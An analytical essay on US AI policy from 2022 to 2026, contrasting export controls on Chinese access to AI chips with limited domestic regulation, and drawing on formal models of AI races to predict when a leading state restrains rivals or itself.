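# US restraint on rivals and restraint on itself in AI policy, 2022–2026

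## Restraining rivals and restraining oneself: the terms and the timeline

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls on computer chips and chipmaking tools to slow China's progress in artificial intelligence. Over the same years it has put few binding limits on its own AI developers, and President Donald Trump revoked the main one on the day he took office in January 2025. But his administration also loosened some of the chip controls in 2025, and in 2026 it returned to overseeing US developers, mostly by voluntary means. The United States leads in AI model capability and computing power, and China is second. One reading of this record, though it doesn't fit all of it, is that a leading state would rather slow others than slow itself. If that is right, it should help predict how Washington will act as AI grows more capable, and whether other countries can expect it to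 join them in accepting limits.

### Three kinds of restraint

Restraint on rivals means a state limiting what another state or its firms can build, buy or use. The standard example is the October 2022 rule that requires American companies to get a government licence before sending the most advanced AI chips to China.

Self-restraint is a measure a state takes to limit its own AI development or that of its firms, or to make that development accountable to the state. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 is an example because it required US developers to tell the government about very large training runs.

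Mutual restraint is an agreement between two or more states to accept limits. Examples between the United States and China are few and limited. In November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they agreed to no inspections to verify this.

Whether a measure counts as restraint on rivals or on oneself depends on whose AI development it is meant to limit, which may not be that of the party the law regulates. An export control on AI chips, for example, regulates the exporter. Nvidia, the Californian company that leads the AI chip market, has to apply for a licence and loses the sale if the government refuses. The control still counts as restraint on rivals because it is meant to slow Chinese AI development.

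Some measures do not fit neatly into either category. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American developer. The think tank American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* treats this as a sign that export controls are spreading from hardware to AI systems themselves. The restriction limits what foreigners can use, so it is restraint on rivals, but it also subjects a US developer of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) to a government order.

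### Why AI depends on chips, and who makes them

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. Each arithmetic operation in this process is called a FLOP, and the total number of FLOPs in a training run measures how much computing went into the model. The figure 10^26 FLOPs, a one followed by 26 zeros, recurs in US policy.

Nvidia's H200, a chip central to the disputes of 2025 and 2026, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A single H200 at full speed would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Twenty thousand of them, working at 40% of their top speed, would need about five months. A developer with fewer or slower chips has to wait longer, train a smaller model or find a method that needs less computing. Developers also need chips to run a finished model for its users. The first US controls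 covered chips for both training and running models, according to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Regulators measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from looking faster merely because it handles shorter, less precise numbers. The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies applies above a combined TPP of 12 million. It would take about 760 H200s to reach that threshold.

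Few firms can make such chips. Nvidia and AMD design them in the United States, and factories in Taiwan produce them. South Korean firms supply much of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The factories' machines come mostly from American, Dutch and Japanese companies, so Washington has worked since 2022 to bring the Netherlands and Japan into the controls. Because there are so few suppliers, most of them in allied countries, Washington can hope to cut off the supply.

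### How an export licence works

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending specified goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the chip controls, gives the president authority over "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules, keeps the list of controlled items, decides on licence applications and enforces the controls. It also keeps the Entity List of foreign companies and people to whom exporters may send listed items only with a licence.

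To sell a controlled chip to a Chinese cloud company, Nvidia must apply to BIS for a licence, and much depends on the licensing policy for that chip and destination. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to agree. Some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application on its merits. A government can therefore allow or block a trade without changing the list of controlled goods. The H200 needed a licence for China before January 2026 and still does, but the odds of getting one have changed.

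US export controls can apply to chips made in Taiwan in two ways. Foreign-made goods are covered if they contain more than a minimal share of American content. They can also be covered if the maker used American technology, software or equipment, which is hard to avoid in advanced chipmaking. BIS used this second route, the foreign direct product rule, against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and extended it to advanced computing in 2022. US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export".

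The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not always write the rules it issues. Its release on the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

### Executive orders, statutes and agency rules

A statute is a law that Congress passes, and changing it takes another statute. An executive order is a written directive from the president. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has the force of law if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress gives the president, and that it stays in effect after that president leaves office. But a successor can normally revoke it immediately by signing another order, without consulting Congress or the courts.

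Richards gives the example of a notice telling workers at federal contractors that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush required the notice in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001 and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Congress can stop such a cycle by writing an order's content into a statute.

Most of the chip controls are rules that BIS issues under the 2018 statute, and BIS has changed them quickly. The November 2026 rule took effect the day it was published, with 60 days for public comment afterwards. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally removed most of it only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. During those eighteen months, companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still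 applied.

### Five questions for every measure

The kind of restraint alone reveals little about how much a measure restrains anyone. Five further questions help.

1. Whom does the measure bind? The legal addressee and the target can be different parties, as with Nvidia and China.

2. Is it binding? Cadence Design Systems, an American software company, pleaded guilty in 2025 to selling chip-design tools to a Chinese military university and paid more than $140 million in penalties. No comparable sanction stands behind the accord on safety controls that six AI companies signed with Trump in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it voluntary, and a Semafor report in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls it "nonbinding".

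3. Who bears the cost? Restraint on rivals is not free for the state that imposes it. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in a single quarter of 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), so a refusal to license puts a good deal of American revenue at stake. A duty to file reports costs a developer far less.

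4. Who checks compliance? Before an H200 goes to China, an independent laboratory in the United States must test it or a representative sample of the shipment, as the law firm Covington (2026) describes. Checking what happens after delivery is harder, and BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China. Under the 2026 accord the checkers are outside auditors whom the AI companies themselves hire, with a deadline of 31 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports.

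5. How easily can someone undo it? A company can drop a voluntary promise. A president can revoke an order with a signature, and an agency can stop enforcing its own rule. A statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and usually the president's agreement.

### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

The dates for the chip controls up to September 2025 follow the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), except for the restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip. The CRS table puts that restriction in May 2025, while Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* puts it in April, when Nvidia disclosed it to investors.

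| Date | Event | Type of restraint | Administration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oct. 2022 | BIS controls exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China | Rivals: imposed | Biden |
| Aug. 2023 | Biden orders limits on US investment in Chinese chips and AI | Rivals: imposed | Biden |
| Oct. 2023 | BIS extends the controls to chips that fall just below the 2022 limits | Rivals: tightened | Biden |
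| Oct. 2023 | Executive order requires developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP | Self: imposed | Biden |
| Nov. 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear launch decisions | Mutual: statement only | Biden |
| Dec. 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, more tools and 140 entities | Rivals: tightened | Biden |
| 15 Jan. 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Rivals: tightened, with limits on third countries | Biden |
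| 20 Jan. 2025 | Trump revokes the 2023 executive order | Self: removed | Trump |
| Feb. 2025 | The United States declines to sign the Paris AI summit declaration | Mutual: declined | Trump |
| Mar. 2025 | BIS adds 42 Chinese entities to the Entity List | Rivals: tightened | Trump |
| Apr. 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China | Rivals: tightened | Trump |
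| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Rivals: loosened | Trump |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan, favouring lighter regulation at home | Self: rejected | Trump |
| Aug. 2025 | BIS approves H20 sales to China for 15% of the proceeds | Rivals: loosened | Trump |
| Dec. 2025 | Trump announces H200 sales to China for a 25% payment | Rivals: loosened | Trump |
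| Dec. 2025 | Executive order directs federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws | Self: opposed | Trump |
| Jan. 2026 | BIS moves the H200 to case-by-case review | Rivals: loosened | Trump |
| June 2026 | The administration restricts foreign access to Anthropic's top models | Rivals: imposed, through a US developer | Trump |
| 29 Sept. 2026 | Six companies sign an accord on internal controls and audits | Self: voluntary | Trump |
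| Sept.–Nov. 2026 | US and Chinese leaders discuss AI | Mutual: under discussion | Trump |
| 19 Nov. 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips in data centres abroad | Rivals: tightened | Trump |
| 3 Dec. 2026 | The administration and the companies set deadlines under the accord | Self: voluntary | Trump |

"Loosened" describes the rule, and loosening a rule does not necessarily increase trade. Six months after BIS eased its policy on the H200, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the chip to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

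### One preference or several

The Biden and second Trump administrations wanted different things. Biden's repeatedly tightened the controls on China and asked US developers for information, a light demand because filing a report does not stop a training run. Trump's dropped the reporting rule, fought state regulation, and both tightened and loosened chip controls. "The US preference" may therefore be several overlapping preferences, but under both presidents the binding measures restricted China's AI development more than America's.

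The change of president in January 2025 offers a rough test. Both policies were legally easy to remove, since the reporting rule rested on an executive order and the chip controls mostly on agency rules. (When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the chip controls that September, writing them into statute was still only an option for Congress.) Trump revoked the reporting rule at once but kept the core of the chip controls, so legal form does not seem to explain the difference. A leading state's preference for restraining others would explain it, but Trump's own history with the chip controls would also explain it. His first administration had begun tightening them on China in 2018, so he kept a policy he had helped start and dropped one that his opponent had added.

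There are also divisions within a single administration and between the branches of government. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them when the White House presented the September 2026 accord. BIS reportedly held back new controls on China in 2025 while trade negotiators were talking to Beijing. After Trump opened the way for H200 exports to China, a bill in the House of Representatives proposed to bar licences for certain chips to China unless Congress passed a law approving each licence.

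## Why a leading state might restrain rivals but not itself

In a race to build a powerful but dangerous technology, a leading state can widen its lead by slowing its rivals. If it slows itself, it loses part of that lead and shares any gain in safety with them. This is the simplest reason to expect a leading state to prefer restraining rivals to restraining itself. It isn't conclusive, because a leader that fears a disaster could use the time its lead gives it to take precautions. Formal models of AI races differ mostly over when a leader would do this.

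### What a lead is worth

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the bleakest version of this argument. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows the growth of capability, a state that pauses for safety while its rival carries on becomes less secure. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which each state does better by cutting safety to the minimum, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off with more of it. An export control counts as a gain in security under this formula because it lowers the rival's capability. But the formula has no term for a disaster, and its conclusion largely follows from that omission. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the same dilemma but rejects it, arguing that racing raises the risks, may bring smaller benefits than it seems to, and makes opponents more likely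 to race.

If AI could cause a disaster, a leader can use some of its lead to make its own AI safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each development team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to the others, where e is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

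Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader picks safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then its chance of ending up with a working AI. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), so the leader can choose safety of up to Δ/e without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, that limit is 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. With enmity of 1, the limit falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

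The paper doesn't discuss export controls, but under its model they could make the race either safer or more dangerous. A control that widens the lead lets the leader be more careful. But safety depends on the lead divided by enmity, so a control that increases the lead by a third and enmity by half makes the race more dangerous. The enmity that matters is the runner-up's, because the condition depends on its willingness to gamble. The leader always uses its whole lead for safety, because the model gives it no other use for the lead. The model therefore doesn't cover a leader that wants a lead for its own sake.

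*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works through a scenario with a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has discovered. It has less left to pick up as it closes the gap, so a leader that stops completely stays ahead for 12 months, twice its nominal lead. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both sides race, but 29% if the leader pauses for those 12 months and does safety research. These figures are illustrative, because several of the inputs, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if the leader develops AI at full speed, come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

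Gan models hardware restrictions as a 25% slowdown in the follower's own research, which extends the pause the leader can take to 13.5 months. If the leader still pauses for only 12 months, the risk falls only from 29% to 28%. If it uses the extra time, the risk falls to 24%. On these numbers, most of the safety benefit of chip controls comes from the leader pausing for longer.

Gan's results on self-restraint are mixed. A monthly limit on risk that applies only to the leader raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the race, when capability is already dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. But a rule that moves computing power from serving customers to safety research lowers the risk to 57% without reducing the leader's lead. Both results depend on the assumption that whoever finishes first also ends the danger from the other side. Without that assumption,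 the 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%, and the safety rule makes no visible difference.

In two other 2026 models, the leader stops while the follower carries on, which is close to the opposite of restraining rivals but not oneself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms and a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is above the threshold. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that at least one firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone. In one equilibrium that remains, the leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

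Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model states directly and let each one either race or pause. In one of their four cases, the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and is fairly sure of winning, while the laggard races because it is less worried and sees a small chance to overtake. The frontrunner needs a comfortable lead for this to happen. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level, and a state then pauses only if it believes a catastrophe would be very severe.

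### When a wider lead backfires

When a leading state holds back a rival, the rival's reaction can undo the benefit. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that learn about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives a state the best chance of winning the race, but also the highest chance of a disaster that hurts both states. A state does badly if it loses the race, but worse if the disaster happens.

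If the rivalry is only moderate, or the follower's technology is too weak to win with, a gap is safer than a tie because the follower waits unless it catches up. A tie is safer if the rivalry is intense and the follower has a decent chance with the technology it already has, since a follower that is behind then cuts corners and the leader may take more risks to get in first. A control that partly works could be more dangerous than either one that leaves the follower hopelessly behind or one that has no effect.

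### Why the two sides don't just make a deal

If racing hurts both sides, they could agree to slow down together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that this depends on how quickly each side sees the other stop. In its model, two firms each keep advancing until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. When the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a definite point. But if they find out slowly enough, racing forever becomes self-enforcing, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival noticing in time to follow.

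In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why states often refuse inspection, the obvious remedy. They model one state that might arm and another that monitors it. A deal has to give the monitor enough access to catch cheating, but not so much that it learns things it could exploit by attacking or by building up its own arms. If inspections revealed only whether the other side was complying, a deal would always be possible. When they reveal much more, there may be no level of access that satisfies both sides.

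Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst for capabilities that are easy to hide or that resemble civilian ones, and in secretive states. AI looks like a hard case, since the same data centre can train a commercial model or a military one. An export control avoids the problem because it doesn't need the rival's consent. Restraining rivals therefore has an advantage that doesn't depend on how much the leader values safety.

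There is also an old argument that a leading state should bind itself. Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000) studies the settlements after the great wars, especially those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A newly dominant state can dominate the others, withdraw, or use its position to build an order that lasts. To build such an order, it accepts some limits on its own power in exchange for the others' agreement to rules that suit it. This takes less effort than constant coercion, and the rules may outlive its dominance. The greater its lead, the more bargaining power it has. Even so, Ikenberry notes that the United States after 1945 tried to leave itself "as unencumbered as possible". In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller doubts that institutions bind powerful states in this way.

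Ikenberry's argument applies imperfectly to AI. The leading states he describes had just won a war, and he thinks binding promises work best between democracies, so the argument fits an American offer to allies better than one to China. A state may also seek a mutual limit for less generous reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage, alongside disarmament and stability, as a goal of negotiations. A leading state could propose a limit that applies to both sides but hurts only its rival.

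Self-restraint can also reassure a rival. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who studies trust between rivals, calls a gesture a costly signal if a state with aggressive aims would hesitate to make it. By that standard, a leading state's limits on itself reassure a rival only if an aggressive state would hesitate to adopt them, because only then are they evidence of the leader's aims.

### A worked example

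The numbers here are illustrative. The leader starts 7 months ahead, and its probability of winning the race is 0.5 plus 0.03 for each month of its lead. Otherwise the follower wins. The probability of a disaster, which affects both states equally, starts at 10%. Export controls add 3 months to the lead. A safety review delays the state that adopts it by 2 months and lowers the probability of a disaster by 2 percentage points. Each state's payoff is its probability of winning times 100, minus the probability of a disaster times 500.

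| Policy | Lead in months | Leader's chance of winning | Risk | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No action | 7 | 71% | 10% | 71 − 50 = 21 | 29 − 50 = −21 |
| Controls on the follower | 10 | 80% | 10% | 80 − 50 = 30 | 20 − 50 = −30 |
| Leader's own review | 5 | 65% | 8% | 65 − 40 = 25 | 35 − 40 = −5 |
| Controls and leader's own review | 8 | 74% | 8% | 74 − 40 = 34 | 26 − 40 = −14 |
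| Both states review, no controls | 7 | 71% | 6% | 71 − 30 = 41 | 29 − 30 = −1 |
| Both states review, with controls | 10 | 80% | 6% | 80 − 30 = 50 | 20 − 30 = −10 |

Controls gain the leader 9 points in every case and lose the follower exactly 9, but they do not improve safety by themselves. The leader's own review delays it by 2 months, which loses it 6 points, but saves it 2% of D, the number of points lost in a disaster. The review therefore benefits the leader only if 0.02 × D is greater than 6, which means D must be greater than 300. The leader gains 4 points (10 − 6) from the review if D is 500 and loses 2 if D is 200.

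With these numbers, the leader restrains both its rival and itself. For it to restrain only its rival, it must put the loss from a disaster below 300, three times the value of winning, or doubt that the review would prevent much. The threshold is lower for restraints that cause less delay. A review that took half a month would lose the leader 1.5 points and be worthwhile whenever the loss from a disaster exceeded 75. A duty to file reports takes almost no time. A leader that refuses even that must think the reports would make almost no difference to safety, expect them to lead to something more burdensome, or have reasons that the example leaves out.

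The review is also a costly signal in Kydd's sense. A leader that counts the disaster as a loss of 500 points gains 4 points by adopting the review unilaterally, while one that counts it as a loss of 100 loses 4. A rival that sees the leader adopt it therefore has some evidence that the leader is the first kind.

If both states estimate the harm from a disaster at less than 300 points, they face a prisoner's dilemma. At 200 points, for example, a state loses 2 points if it reviews alone, but each gains 8 if both review, because both lose the same number of months and neither falls behind the other.

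The follower's payoff is negative in every row, but it loses much less in some rows than in others. Suppose the leader has already adopted controls and its own review, for payoffs of 34 to the leader and −14 to the follower. If the follower then adds a review and the leader drops the controls, the leader's payoff rises by 7 to 41 and the follower's rises by 13 to −1. The leader's payoff is higher still in the last row, where the follower adds a review and the controls stay in place.

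Whether the leader can keep its controls and still get the follower to review depends on how much the follower fears a disaster. A follower that puts the harm from a disaster at 500 points gains 4 points by reviewing even under controls, so its threat to withhold the review isn't believable. A follower that puts the harm at 200 loses 2 points by reviewing. It would need at least two-thirds of a month of relief from the controls to make up for that loss, and it would naturally ask for all three months. The leader would still gain by agreeing, since the follower's review is worth 16 points to it and it loses 9 by giving up the controls. A follower therefore has a reason to sound less worried about disaster than it is.

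The leader could also offer the laggard something other than relief from controls. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The laggard would also want inspections that protect its secrets. If it fears a disaster as much as the leader does, it would refuse a deal whose inspections exposed secrets worth more than its 13-point gain.

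The example omits the losses that real controls impose on the leader, such as reduced chip sales. If these losses came to more than 9 points, the leader would do better without the controls. If the follower made enough of its own chips to cut the controls' effect from three months to one, the break-even point would fall to 3 points.

### Five predictions

1. The leader refuses even cheap limits on itself. The published support is partial. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* implies that a state will resist anything that slows its capability, and Gan's risk ceiling is a case where a limit on the leader alone does harm. The words "even cheap" are an inference, and a shaky one. In both the worked example and Gan's scenario, a leader that takes catastrophe seriously should accept a limit that costs it little or none of its lead.

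2. Controls on rivals weaken when they cost the leader's firms money, or when the leader can trade them for something it wants. This is an inference from the worked example. Gan says plainly that the costs of slowing the follower are outside the model.

3. A leader that wants time for safety spends its lead on safety, and one that wants dominance doesn't. The first half comes from Armstrong and colleagues, whose leader sets its safety at its lead divided by enmity. The second half follows from the security formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, under which more lead is always better. Joining the two into a test of a government's motives is an inference. The evidence to look for is what the leader does at home with the months its controls gain.

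4. The follower finds substitutes, retaliates, and asks for relief as the price of a deal. Stafford and Trager's pact is a published model of the last part, although there the leader pays in shared discoveries. Substitution and retaliation are inferences, since the race models described above don't give the follower those moves.

5. Self-restraint returns after incidents at home or as the lead narrows. The first half is an inference with good support: an incident should raise the perceived danger, and in the models of both Roussel and colleagues and Fudenberg and Koh greater danger favours pausing. The second half is an inference that some of the models contradict. A smaller lead buys less safety in the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, and Roussel and colleagues find the strongest pull towards racing near parity. The best case for it is that a leader about to lose its advantage may want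 to freeze the race while it is still ahead. Gan gives this little comfort. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a cheating follower could catch up faster and faster, and in the main example an agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. Give the follower more computing power to start with, at the same six-month lag, and that point comes sooner.

### Two rival explanations

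All these models treat a state as a single decision-maker with one set of aims. The American record might have more to do with which people made the decisions, or whom they listened to.

The first possible explanation is a change of party. Perhaps Democrats regulate AI companies, Republicans don't, and both are hostile to China. Domestic limits should then change with the party in the White House, whatever the size of the American lead, while controls on China should survive elections. Party alone wouldn't explain why a president changed course mid-term, so a Republican administration that loosened chip controls or returned to domestic oversight would need another motive. Changes of leadership may also matter whichever party wins. Jane Vaynman argues that the uncertainty they create can help adversaries reach arms control agreements, according to New Books Network's page on *Enemies in Agreement*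 (2026). If so, a transition could be an opening for mutual restraint.

The other possible explanation is industry lobbying. Firms generally want few rules at home and open markets abroad, so this explanation leads to the same first two predictions for a simpler reason. But it also implies that controls should weaken where an American company loses sales, even if Washington gets nothing from Beijing in return, and hold where no large company objects. Policy should follow companies' campaigns more closely than it follows incidents or the size of the lead. Companies' interests also differ, since a chipmaker wants to sell to China, while an AI developer may be glad to see its Chinese competitors run short of chips. Established firms do not always oppose regulation, either. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention to slow AI would mainly protect incumbents.

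A Republican administration's refusal of domestic limits tells us very little, because all three explanations predict it. If a Democratic administration refused limits that industry did not oppose, that would be better evidence that a leading state prefers not to restrain itself. If a Republican administration imposed binding limits on American developers against their wishes, that would be hard to explain by party or industry influence. It would be consistent with a leading state's preference only if an incident or a narrowing of the US lead had come first.

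## Chip export controls on China, 2022 to January 2025

The Biden administration tightened chip export controls on China in four rounds between October 2022 and January 2025, even as American companies lost sales. This suggests that industry lobbying alone did not drive US policy. Each round after the first targeted a route to advanced chips that the earlier rules had left open.

### October 2022: chips, tools and people

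On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's access to finished AI chips and the means of making them. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. Link speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging results. BIS would review most applications under a presumption of denial.

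The rule also required licences for certain advanced chipmaking machines, because a ban on buying chips would do little if China could make its own. Even an ordinary item under US export jurisdiction needed a licence if the seller knew it was going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. "US persons", including American citizens and companies, needed a licence to help such a factory, even if they were only servicing equipment that US export rules did not otherwise cover. A separate control applied to parts for Chinese supercomputers above a certain size.

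BIS gave the industry no chance to comment before the rule took effect. A year later, it argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

### Working out a chip's score

In 2023 BIS renamed the measure total processing performance (TPP) and defined it more exactly, as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Data sheets usually count that as two operations, so multiplying the advertised speed by the bit length usually gives the TPP. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the results. The calculation excludes the faster speeds that makers advertise for data full of zeros.

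Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips both needed a licence. The A100, launched in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4% over the limit, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS seems to have set the limits to cover this chip. The newer H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and has faster links.

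In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processing power as the A100, and so the same TPP of 4,992, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second. A chip needed a licence only if it met both parts of the test, so the A800 did not need one. Nvidia made a similar version of the H100, the H800. The slower links made large clusters less efficient, but each chip could still calculate as fast as the original.

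### Chips made outside the United States

To reach chips made in Taiwan, the October 2022 controls relied on the foreign direct product rule. It applies when a chip meets two conditions:

- **Product.** The chip is over the performance limit and is the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, or comes from a plant that depends on equipment of which that is true.
- **Destination.** The seller knows that the chip is going to China, or into a computer or component bound for China.

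If a Taiwanese factory uses American machines to etch an AI chip for a British designer, the designer needs a US government licence to sell the chip to a cloud company in Shanghai, even though no American company takes part in the sale.

The 2022 rule also covered chip designs sent out of China. If a Chinese company uses American software to design an advanced chip, sending the files to Taiwan for manufacture can require a US licence. A factory that knowingly makes the chip without that licence also breaks US law. BIS explained that Chinese-designed chips had previously ended up in military projects.

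Later rounds extended the destination condition to more countries and finally, in January 2025, to the whole world.

The Entity List applies to named companies. To add one, officials need "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

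In October 2022 BIS applied a stricter foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. The rule extended US export controls to a wider range of foreign-made goods supplied to these organisations, which included several national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

A company can evade any such list by trading under a name that isn't on it, which is one reason to combine the list with controls that cover a whole country.

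### October 2023: the slowed chips

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore dropped link speed from the test for which chips needed a licence. BIS told one commenter that it had kept the link-speed criterion, but the regulation doesn't contain one. Any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and H800.

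If BIS had limited only each chip's TPP, Nvidia could have complied by selling smaller chips in larger numbers. BIS therefore added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 came under the strictest controls if its density was 5.92 or more.

The A100, for example, measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.04. If it were cut into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but would still need a licence because its density would remain 6.04. If it were cut into four, each would have a TPP of 1,248 and none would need a licence, but the buyer would need four times as many chips and the extra links between them.

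BIS also created a lower tier for chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large models. This tier covered chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send these chips to China after giving BIS 25 days' notice, unless the government objected. Most gaming chips were exempt.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 296 × 8 = 2,368, about 15% of the H100's. Its silicon is the same size as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9. A chip that size escaped both tiers only if its TPP was below 2,400, and the H20's is almost 99% of that limit.

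| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Caught in October 2022? | Caught in October 2023? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No, links too slow | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No, links too slow | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale; TPP too low | No, TPP and density too low |

The H20 could have full-speed links because the 2023 rule no longer restricted link speed. The rule did not restrict memory either, and the H20 had faster memory than the H100, which helps a great deal in running a finished model. The H20 was a poor chip for training but useful for serving customers. It stayed outside the controls until April 2025.

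The 2023 revision also dealt with purchases outside China. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with a presumption of approval for most buyers there. A company with its headquarters or parent in China now faced a presumption of denial wherever it was located. BIS only asked for comments on renting computing power over the internet. The AI Diffusion Rule later set some conditions on such rentals in January 2025.

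### December 2024: memory and machines

In 2024, China's hopes of making its own AI chips still depended on foreign memory and machines. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) lists new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep AI processors from being idle much of the time.

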